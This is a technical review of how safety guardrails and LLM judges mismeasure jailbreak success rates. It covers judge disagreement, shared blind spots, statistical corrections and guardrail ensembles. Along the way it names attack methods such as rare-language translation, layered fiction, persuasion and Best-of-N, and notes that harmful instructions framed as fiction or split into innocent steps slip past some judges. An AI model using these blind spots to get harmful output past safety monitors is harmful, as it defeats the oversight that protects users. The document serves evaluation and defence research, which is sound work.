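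*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven judges, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, and found that the Llama Guards differed systematically from StrongREJECT, which scores how far a response helps with the harmful request. A systematic difference would shift the average over many responses, whereas random disagreements would partly cancel out. Agreement was lowest (kappa 0.095) on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Each response to such an attack may be harmless by itself, so the verdict can depend on how much of the conversation the judge evaluates.

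To isolate the effect of language, a researcher needs matched translations, as in the earlier tests of form. The sets in each language also need similar shares of unsafe responses, since kappa would otherwise differ even if the guardrails worked equally well in both languages.

### When guardrails agree on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and two guardrails flag the same 20 of them and nothing else. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but both guardrails have missed 60% of the harmful responses.

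*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether agreement among judges predicts their accuracy. It gave each response a concordance score, from 0 when the judges split evenly to 1 when they all agreed. It then compared the average score for each type of harmful request with the judges' accuracy against human labels. The judges were not reliably more accurate on the types where they agreed more, which suggests that they share some of their mistakes. An earlier section described the same problem with Jev and Llama Guard 3, which passed many of the same harmful responses.

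Results from *RAG-Safety-Bench* suggest that guardrails may miss some of the same harmful responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three guardrails on the responses and also had Claude Opus 4.7 check whether each one contained the harmful answer. Averaged over models and conditions, about 24% did, but at least two guardrails flagged only 17.4%. When the researchers read examples from this gap, they found some that the guardrails probably should have flagged, mainly about historical events and nonviolent crimes. Others gave the harmful answer with a note that it was for educational purposes. A correct answer isn't always harmful, so the gap doesn't measure the number of misses.

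Scoring a guardrail against labels it helped create also exaggerates its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 got a perfect score when it also supplied the reference labels. Using a majority vote of three guardrails as the reference labels causes a milder form of this problem, because each guardrail matches the majority whenever at least one of the others agrees with it.

People therefore need to check some of the responses on which the guardrails agree, including those that all of them passed. With two guardrails, a researcher could draw 50 responses from each of the four combinations of verdicts and have people label them without seeing those verdicts. The researcher would then need to weight each combination's results by its share of all outputs, because disputed responses are far more common in this sample than in the full set.

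## What changing the guardrail does to a safety result

A safety paper can use flag rates to support a claim about a level ("5% of outputs are unsafe"), an order ("model A is safer than model B") or an effect ("this method halves the risk"). Switching to another guardrail nearly always changes the level. Whether it also changes the order or the effect depends on which errors the guardrails make and whether they make them equally often for everything being compared.

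The table shows a hypothetical method for making a target model safer, with three sets of guardrail errors.

| Guardrail's errors | True unsafe rate, before and after | Flag rate, before and after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of unsafe outputs, never flags safe ones | 10%, 5% | 8.0%, 4.0% | 50% |
| Misses 20% of unsafe outputs, flags 5% of safe ones | 10%, 5% | 12.5%, 8.8% | 30% |
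| The same at first, but misses 60% of unsafe outputs after the change | 10%, 10% | 12.5%, 8.5% | 32% |

None of the flag rates in the table matches the true rate of harmful outputs. If the guardrail misses the same share of harmful outputs with and without the method, the measured risk still halves when the true risk does. False alarms add almost the same amount to both rates, so they make the relative reduction look smaller. In the last row, the method only changed how the model writes, which made harm harder for the guardrail to detect, but the result looks as good as a real halving of the risk.

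Constant errors are less of a problem for ranking models. If a guardrail has the same error rates on two models and flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones, the model with more unsafe outputs has the higher expected flag rate. With the error rates in the middle row, a true gap of 5 percentage points would shrink to 3.75 points. The order would still be right, but the researcher would need a larger sample to detect the gap.

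Real success rates can change much more than in this example. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) scored the same 12 million completions with two guardrails, and the success rate was 4.4% under Granite Guardian and 0.3% under HarmBench's classifier. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examined vulnerability scanners, which automatically attack a model and report how often the attacks succeed. Their scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

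### Equal accuracy, different success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when two attack success rates can show that one system is safer than another. It treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. For a comparison to be valid, the two probabilities must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its own probability accurately.

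Published comparisons often fail the first condition because they give the methods different numbers of attempts. In a 2023 comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, a new attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the older method had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 7B with no attack, repeated this 50 times, and reached a success rate of 0.83.

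The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another study and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The condition can also fail because of the judge, meaning a guardrail or any other automatic labeller. In their example, one judge labels the responses of two systems, A and B, which both respond harmfully to half of the attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but the expected attack success rate based on its labels is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

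These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on system A, and a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on system B. The expected counts for 1,000 responses from each system are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless but flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 460 | 600 |
| Wrong labels | 200 | 200 |

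Equal accuracy doesn't prevent the gap because accuracy depends on the sum of misses and false alarms, while the error in the success rate depends on their difference. On system A, the judge misses 120 successes and raises 80 false alarms, so it counts 40 successes too few. On system B, it misses 50 and raises 150 false alarms, so it counts 100 too many. A judge with 80% accuracy could give a success rate anywhere from 30% to 70% for a system whose true rate is 50%.

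Equal ranking ability doesn't make the two systems' flag rates comparable either. A single judge might produce both pairs of error rates, one at a stricter threshold and the other at a looser one. If system B's writing style raises all its scores a little, the judge can rank B's responses as well as A's and still flag more of B's.

With p for a system's true share of harmful responses and FPR for the false-positive rate, the gap between two flag rates is

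flag rate A − flag rate B = (p_A − p_B) × (recall_A − FPR_A) + p_B × (recall_A − recall_B) + (1 − p_B) × (FPR_A − FPR_B).

Only the first term contains the true difference between the systems. In the example, that term is zero and the other two are −0.07 each. With the guardrail's error rates unchanged, System A would look as unsafe as B only if A's true rate rose from 50% to 73%. When harm is rare, differences in the false-positive rate matter most. If 5% of B's responses are harmful, a 2-point difference in the false-positive rate changes the measured gap by 1.9 points, while a 20-point difference in recall changes it by 1 point.

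Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed which of two Claude models looked safer. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tested their attack on both models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much judges' accuracy varies with the target model and the attack. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, four target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five ways of sending the requests, including plain prompting. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the 1,437 responses (22%) rated 3 or more counted as harmful.

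The study then ran four judges (Llama Guard 3, Aegis, JailJudge and HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier) on 2,746 of these responses, half of which were harmful for every combination of model and attack. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the target model. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

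Moving the threshold would not have fixed this. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, and random scoring would give 50%.

Llama Guard 3 would probably do better on a random sample of outputs than the roughly coin-flip accuracy found here. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful, so every harmless response in the set was one that StrongREJECT had misclassified. But attack success rates count flagged responses, so mistakes among those responses directly affect the published figure.

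To estimate the effect on published rates, the study multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the case it highlights, Best-of-N would have ranked first without this correction but had the lowest rate after it. A hypothetical attack with a 90% success rate and 20% precision would fall to 18%, while one with a 50% success rate and 60% precision would fall only to 30%.

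Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to false alarms because it can draw up to 10,000 responses to a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any one of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 harmless responses to each.

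The corrected order is also provisional, because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but can't add back missed harm, and nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed. The correction also suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged response. If an evaluation instead collects ten flagged responses to the same request, 20% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one response is harmful. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success.

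### From first place to last

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attack methods on three target models with 50 harmful requests, and judged success in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. Qwen3-30B used the StrongREJECT instructions to assess whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the average success rates of four methods across the three models.

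| Attack method | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Persuasion ranked first under Qwen3-30B and second to last under keyword matching. When the researchers read 50 of the responses behind the translation result, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone cause harm.

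No single judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier gave translation a far higher rate than Qwen3-30B did, but gave layered fiction 0% where Qwen3-30B gave 37.3%. Adjusting for strictness by a constant amount therefore couldn't make the three columns agree.

Part of the difference arises because keyword matching counted a success if any of several responses to a request succeeded, while the classifier judged only one response, picked by a separate model. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to test the judges against, and they don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the translation method's drop from 144 successes to 4 in 150 cases.

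Repeating a plain request widened the differences between the judges. With one response per request, Llama 2 had a success rate of 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

The ranking of methods can also reverse while the judge stays the same. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, a rewriting method scored 64% on Vicuna and layered fiction scored 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each method to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and layered fiction rose to 66%.

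### Compliance filed as evasion

When a judge has more than two labels, it can give harmful answers the wrong one, which can make the attack success rate drop sharply. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, sent the same 900 attack prompts to two target models and gave eight general-purpose models the same instructions to label the responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows six of these eight judges.

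| Judge | Complied: Qwen2.5 7B | Complied: Gemma 3 12B | Did not refuse: Qwen2.5 7B | Did not refuse: Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

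On Qwen's responses, the highest compliance rate is about 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest. The small judges detected that the target models hadn't refused. But of the 152 responses that the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled as compliance, Gemma 2 9B labelled 137 as evasion.

Overall agreement doesn't reveal this failure. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of Gemma 3's 900 responses as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them because most were refusals. A researcher who checked only agreement would have accepted this judge and reported that no attack succeeded. A simple count of the responses under each label would have revealed the problem by showing 180 evasions and no compliances.

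Bin Safi traces the errors to the form of the answers. The judges' instructions describe evasion as a retreat into fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail, and the small judges seem to have labelled fictional answers as evasion whether or not they contained harmful detail. The reference judge found 26 compliant answers among Qwen's responses to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of those 26 as compliance, while gpt-oss 20B labelled all of them as compliance. This failure could make a safety method appear to work when it merely led the target model to put the same harmful instructions into stories.

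A guardrail with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels can't make this mistake, but Bin Safi didn't test any two-label judges. gpt-oss-safeguard labelled the same responses without collapsing, and its labels gave compliance rates of 21.4% and 17.7%. Qwen3Guard could similarly label harmful answers "Controversial", so researchers who use it should check how many responses get each label.

### Orders and effects that survived

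The order of the target models stays stable across guardrails, even though the order of the attack methods changed in the same data. The table shows the average success rate of all eight attacks against each model, calculated from Nguyen and colleagues' results.

| Target model | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
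| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

All the judges rank Vicuna as the most vulnerable model and Llama 2 as the least. One likely reason they agree is that each model was tested on the same mix of attacks. A judge that mistakes translated requests for successes raises the rates of all three models without favouring one of them. In a comparison of attack methods, the same mistake raises only the translation method's rate. The size of the differences between models was less stable than their order. Vicuna's rate was about 1.9 times Llama 2's under keyword matching and the classifier, but 4.7 times under Qwen3-30B.

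Zhang's rewordings of a judge's instructions also changed the harmful rates, but DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models and MiniMax the safest under all 12 wordings. The average Kendall's tau between rankings, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.89. On average, then, two rankings differed in the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs. The reversals occurred mainly among the four models in the middle, whose rates were closer together.

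*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scorer. The standard deviation of a model's rank was 1.30 to 2.57 places for the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, and at most 0.78 places for the six models ranked above or below them. People choosing between similar models are usually comparing those in the middle, where ranks are less stable.

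Two judges can rank models with a high tau and still put different models first. In *False Floors* (2026), two judges scored identical responses and their safety rankings had a tau of 0.859, but they disagreed about which model was safest and shared three of their top five. Their rankings of how often models refuse harmless requests had a tau of 0.498 and shared one of the top five.

Sampling error can also cause reversals. *False Floors* calculated that, with samples of 139, chance alone would make 99.2% of model pairs swap places on at least one of 16 attacks, even if all models were equally vulnerable to each attack. A researcher who finds a reversal after changing the guardrail should therefore first check whether the original difference was larger than sampling error.

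Large effects have also kept at least their direction when the judge changed. Earlier examples are the trends in *RAG-Safety-Bench* and the drop in unsafe answers after Alibaba's safety training. The C-SafeGen paper reported no comparison between judges. *ShallowDefend* gives its results under several judges because an improvement under one may not appear under another.

Where a result held after the guardrail changed, the true difference was probably large compared with any difference in the judge's error rates, or the outputs were similar enough in form for those error rates to be nearly equal. Most reversals involved different kinds of output, such as translations and stories, or models with similar rates. A large difference between two models on the same prompts is therefore more trustworthy than a ranking of attack methods that produce different kinds of text.

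Agreement among judges doesn't prove that their ranking is correct. All eight of Bin Safi's judges rated Qwen2.5 more compliant than Gemma 3. But when people labelled a sample of about 90 to 100 responses from each model, the estimated compliance rates were 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma 3. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma 3 runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so the judges' ranking may be right, but the human labels don't confirm it.

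## Correcting, combining and reporting guardrail measurements

If a researcher knows a guardrail's error rates, they can work backwards from its flag rate to the true share of unsafe outputs, p. Rearranging the flag-rate formula from the first section gives

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' outputs.

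Two guardrails tested by Eiras and colleagues show how it works. On responses in their original style, Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of harmful ones and flagged 12% of harmless ones, while ShieldGemma missed 50% and flagged 10%. Suppose 20% of a target model's outputs are unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flags 96% of the unsafe outputs (19.2 points) and 12% of the safe ones (9.6 points), so its flag rate is 28.8%. ShieldGemma's is 18.0%. The corrections are

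Llama Guard 3: (0.288 − 0.12) ÷ 0.84 = 0.20

ShieldGemma: (0.180 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 0.20.

If only 2% of the outputs are unsafe, Llama Guard 3 flags 13.7%, and 86% of its flags are false alarms.

A guardrail's false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate of harm equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of both error rates. For Llama Guard 3 this happens at 75%, so it overstates harm in almost any realistic evaluation. ShieldGemma's errors cancel at about 17%, so it overstates harm when the true rate is lower and understates it when the true rate is higher.

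### When the error rates are wrong

The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. Eiras and colleagues used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, so Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate of 12% comes from six false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the corrected rate with the formula

standard error = √(f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a) ÷ s + p² × b(1 − b) ÷ u) ÷ (1 − a − b),

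where f is the flag rate on n outputs, a is the false-positive rate on s safe examples, and b is the false-negative rate on u unsafe examples. The table applies the formula, with their adjustments for small samples, to 2,000 outputs.

| Guardrail | True unsafe rate | Flag rate | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 20% | 28.8% | 8% to 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 20% | 18.0% | 0% to 36% |
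| Llama Guard 3 | 2% | 13.7% | 0% to 10% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 10.8% | 0% to 20% |

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled examples, so scoring more outputs would hardly reduce it. ShieldGemma's intervals are wider because its correction divides by 0.40 instead of 0.84, which magnifies errors more. The intervals may also be too optimistic. Eiras and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the newer guardrails on this test data or similar data, in which case the guardrails would make more errors on new text.

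Error rates from a different kind of text can make the correction useless. Suppose a target model writes stories, 20% of them unsafe. ShieldGemma missed 70% of harmful stories and flagged 4% of harmless ones, so it would flag 9.2% overall. Correcting this with its error rates for the original style gives −2%, which is clearly wrong because a rate can't be negative. The same mistake with Llama Guard 3 gives 26%, which is also wrong but harder to notice because it is a plausible rate.

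Using one pair of error rates for two target models can be worse than not correcting. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the example of a judge that flags 46% of one model's responses and 60% of another's, although half of each model's responses are harmful. Correcting both figures with the judge's average error rates across the two models gives 38% and 62%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Correcting each figure with the error rates for that model gives 50% for both.

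Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method. They cite a case in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

The correction also fails when a guardrail can't detect the harm. With ShieldGemma's error rates for finance, the denominator is −0.03, so the corrected rate would fall as the flag rate rose.

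### Labelling a sample from each target model

To avoid borrowing error rates, people can label a random sample of each target model's outputs without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels, then subtracts the guardrail's average error in that sample:

estimate = flag rate on all outputs − (flag rate in the labelled sample − unsafe share in the labelled sample).

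Suppose Llama Guard 3 flags 28.8% of 2,000 outputs, and people label another 200. In those 200, the guardrail flags 19 safe outputs and misses 2 unsafe ones, so it overcounts unsafe outputs by 17, or 8.5% of the 200. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is 28.8% − 8.5% = 20.3%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for any sample size, and that its variance is

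f(1 − f) ÷ n + (share of wrong verdicts − average error²) ÷ m,

where m is the number of labelled outputs. In the example, the 95% interval is 20.3% ± 4.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given about ± 5.5 points, so the guardrail was worth roughly 70 extra labels.

The method also works for risk scores. Replacing both flag rates with mean risk scores gives an estimate of the share of unsafe outputs, even if the guardrail is badly calibrated.

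Prediction-powered inference gives a biased result if the labelled sample has a different share of unsafe outputs from the unlabelled data. On Eiras and colleagues' balanced set, Llama Guard 3 overcounted harm by 4 points. If the true rate in the unlabelled data were 2% and the flag rate 13.7%, prediction-powered inference would subtract those 4 points and estimate 9.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 2%, because it accounts for the false positive and false negative rates separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods in simulations and therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction.

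That is a good argument when the labels come from an older or deliberately balanced dataset. But it depends on the guardrail having the same error rates on both sets, and the tests of writing style showed that the rates often differ. With a fresh random sample from each target model, prediction-powered inference is safer because it then needs no assumption about error rates.

### How many labels are enough

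A guardrail that makes many errors can add more noise than information. To prevent this, the researcher can give it a weight, w:

estimate = unsafe share in the labelled sample + w × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate in the labelled sample).

Setting w = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting w = 0 leaves out the guardrail's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human labels, which the researcher can estimate from the labelled sample. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen outputs people would have to label, assuming Eiras and colleagues' error rates and an unlimited supply of unlabelled outputs.

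| True rate and margin | Guardrail | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, w = 1 | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% ± 5 points | Llama Guard 3 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 110 |
| 20% ± 5 points | ShieldGemma | 250 | 1,170 | 280 | 200 |
| 2% ± 1 point | Llama Guard 3 | 750 | 5,680 | 4,020 | 660 |
| 2% ± 1 point | ShieldGemma | 750 | 22,380 | 3,850 | 730 |

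At a true rate of 20%, using Llama Guard 3 can reduce the labelling needed by more than half. At 2%, even the best weight reduces it by only about an eighth, and the two unweighted methods need several times as many labels as labelling without a guardrail.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs needs an accuracy of about 85% when half the outputs are unsafe, 89% when a fifth are, and 98% when 2% are. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

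They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This is too optimistic as a general guide, because the corrected rate in the example is zero and the interval therefore has no lower half. If the same judge had flagged 50% of outputs instead of 30%, the interval from 200 labels would be about 21 points wide.

Researchers can use fewer labels if they choose carefully how many examples of each class to label. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling ten examples of each class first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. With Llama Guard 3's error rates and a flag rate of 28.8%, the best mix is about four safe examples for each unsafe one.

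When harm is rare, it helps to have people read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. Suppose Llama Guard 3 flags 274 of 2,000 outputs, and people find that 38 of the flagged outputs are harmful. They then read a random 300 of the 1,726 unflagged outputs and find no harm. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 17, are harmful. The harmful share of all 2,000 outputs is therefore between 1.9% and 2.8%. This estimate required 574 labels.

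All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that people often disagree, and that benchmarks commonly reduce their answers to a single label. If one team of annotators would label 15% of outputs unsafe and another would label 25% of the same outputs unsafe, an interval of ± 5 points around one team's result accounts for sampling error but not for the disagreement between teams. Researchers should have at least two people label each output and report how often they agree.

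### Combining several guardrails

A researcher can combine several guardrails instead of correcting one. The simplest rules count an output as unsafe if any guardrail flags it, or if a majority do. The table compares these rules for Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which missed 2% of harmful responses and flagged 12% of harmless ones in the same test. It shows the results when the guardrails' errors are independent and when they overlap as much as possible.

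| Rule | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, overlapping errors | False alarms, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.04% | 30.3% | 2% | 12% |
| Majority | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4% | 12% |

A majority vote cuts false alarms to less than a third of Llama Guard 3's rate if the guardrails' errors are independent, but it is no better than Llama Guard 3 alone if the errors overlap.

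Shared training data, like the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier, makes guardrails' errors more likely to overlap. If the data omit or mislabel a type of harm, every guardrail trained on them may make the same mistake, and the vote will repeat it. When the errors of k guardrails have an average correlation of r, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as averaging k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent guardrails would. For example, three guardrails with an average error correlation of 0.5 reduce random error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

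*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much judges' errors overlap on responses to attacks. It selected responses that all but one of its judges had labelled wrongly, then tested the remaining judge on them. If errors were independent, that judge would have been about as accurate as usual, but for three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. Averaging the judges' scores also didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings. The responses were hard cases because another judge had already flagged all of them, so voting may work better on ordinary outputs.

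Averaging risk scores keeps more information than counting votes, but the researcher should recalibrate each guardrail first. Otherwise, a guardrail that gives nearly every output a score close to 0 or 1 has too much influence on the average. Temperature scaling isn't enough, because it can leave a guardrail's mean score different from the true unsafe rate. If each guardrail's mean score matches that rate after recalibration, the mean of the averaged scores matches it too.

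Guardrails also differ in strictness, which a researcher can correct for by setting their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. The researcher takes, say, 200 outputs that people have labelled safe and sets each guardrail's threshold so that exactly ten score above it. Every guardrail then has a false-positive rate of about 5%, and the researcher can compare how much harm each one catches. But with only ten false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The method doesn't work for guardrails that give most outputs the same score, as many reasoning guardrails do, and the thresholds may not give the same false-positive rate on another target model's outputs.

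The rule for combining guardrails should depend on the claim it has to support. Flagging an output when any guardrail flags it suits a search for rare harm, if people read the flagged outputs. A majority vote or an average is better for estimating a rate. But a combination is still a classifier with its own error rates, so its flag rate needs the same correction from human labels as a single guardrail's.

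### The AILuminate ensemble

MLCommons uses an ensemble of evaluator models for AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chat systems on 12 categories of hazard. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that a single ready-made evaluator might favour systems from its own developer. They considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis and ShieldGemma, along with general-purpose models such as Llama and Mistral. The final ensemble contains fine-tuned guardrails and general-purpose models given written instructions.

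For the training data, several AI systems answered practice prompts from the benchmark. Three people labelled each response, and the majority decided. The team also adjusted each evaluator's threshold according to the entropy of its verdict, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −(p_safe × ln p_safe + p_unsafe × ln p_unsafe).

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the two labels are equally likely, and falls to 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Moving the threshold to reduce missed violations increases false alarms, and vice versa. MLCommons keeps secret exactly which models its ensemble uses and how it combines them, so that developers can't use the ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score.

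Ghosh and colleagues chose the combining rule mainly to minimise missed violations and give repeatable results. They say the rule therefore has a high false-alarm rate, and that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. A system's error band can span several grades.

The grades are based on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference, which Ghosh and colleagues build from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and 3 or more is graded "Poor". False alarms don't cancel out in this ratio, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that evaluator error matters less for grades because it affects the reference too. Suppose the reference violates the policy in 1% of responses and another system in 4%, a ratio of 4. If the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 5% of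 safe responses, the measured rates are 5.95% and 8.8%. The ratio falls to 1.48, which changes the system's grade from "Poor" to "Good".

A jailbreak benchmark followed in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) used an improved subset of the original ensemble to evaluate every system with and without attacks. It reports the drop in the share of safe responses under attack, called the resilience gap. If the evaluator's error rates are the same in both conditions, its errors make the gap look smaller but do not otherwise bias it. However, attacks can change the form of the responses, which can change the error rates.

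MLCommons reports that this evaluator passes 17.1% of violating responses and flags 29.7% of safe ones. MLCommons considers these error rates not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions and planned a more accurate version 1.0 for early 2026. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the published grades. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems were "Very Good" without attacks, a grade that requires at most half the reference's violation rate. If the evaluator had flagged 29.7% of those systems' safe responses, the reference's measured violation rate would have to be at least 59%. MLCommons probably measured the error rates on a harder mix of responses, so readers can't use them to correct the published scores.

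### Deciding which outputs people should read

Disagreement between guardrails is more useful for choosing which responses to check than for deciding which guardrail is right. Reading disputed responses is a quick way to find errors, but estimating a rate also requires the weighted sample of undisputed responses described earlier.

A second model can also predict when a guardrail is wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, developed such a model for services whose privacy rules stop people from reading users' messages. It takes a text and the guardrail's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. They tested three guardrails on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text. To simulate a shift to unfamiliar data, they built the predictor for each dataset using only the other 12.

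Granite Guardian's 2-billion-parameter version was right on 58% of inputs, averaged over datasets. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, was correct 84% of the time when predicting whether the guardrail was right. With only two possible labels, predicting that a verdict is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, so much of this gain may only mean that GPT-5.4 classifies these texts better than a small guardrail does. The gains for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were smaller, at 9 to 14 points.

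The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Faulkner and colleagues measured calibration for smaller predictors but not for GPT-5.4, which gave only yes-or-no answers. The lowest average ECE was 20.6%, which is too large for the average prediction to serve as an estimate of the guardrail's accuracy, and the researchers advise against using it that way.

The ranking was more useful, because the best predictors could retain 24% to 36% of each guardrail's verdicts with an error rate of at most 10% by keeping only those with the highest predicted probabilities. A researcher could send the remaining verdicts to people or to a stronger model. However, the tests used inputs instead of target models' responses. The cutoffs also came from the test results, so a new project would need its own labelled sample to choose a cutoff.

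### What a report should contain

The table lists what researchers should publish with a guardrail measurement, and what a reader can't rule out if an item is missing.

| Item | What its absence can conceal |
|---|---|
| Guardrail version, policy, template, scoring rule and threshold | A different definition of harm, or settings chosen after seeing the results |
| Number of responses per prompt, and the rule for counting a success | A high rate that comes from repeated attempts |
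| Uncorrected flag rate and mean risk score | How much of the result comes from the correction |
| Number of human-labelled outputs, how the researchers chose them, and agreement between annotators | Error rates borrowed from other text, or labels that another team would dispute |
| Both error rates for each target model and attack method | A difference between models that comes from the guardrail |
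| Corrected rate, with an interval that includes uncertainty in the error rates | A difference that chance could explain |
| Results from a second guardrail on the same outputs | A conclusion that depends on the choice of guardrail |
| Whether the guardrail also filtered, selected or trained the outputs | Harm that remains because the guardrail can't see it |
| Stored prompts, responses and verdicts, at least for auditors | Mistakes that only rescoring would reveal |
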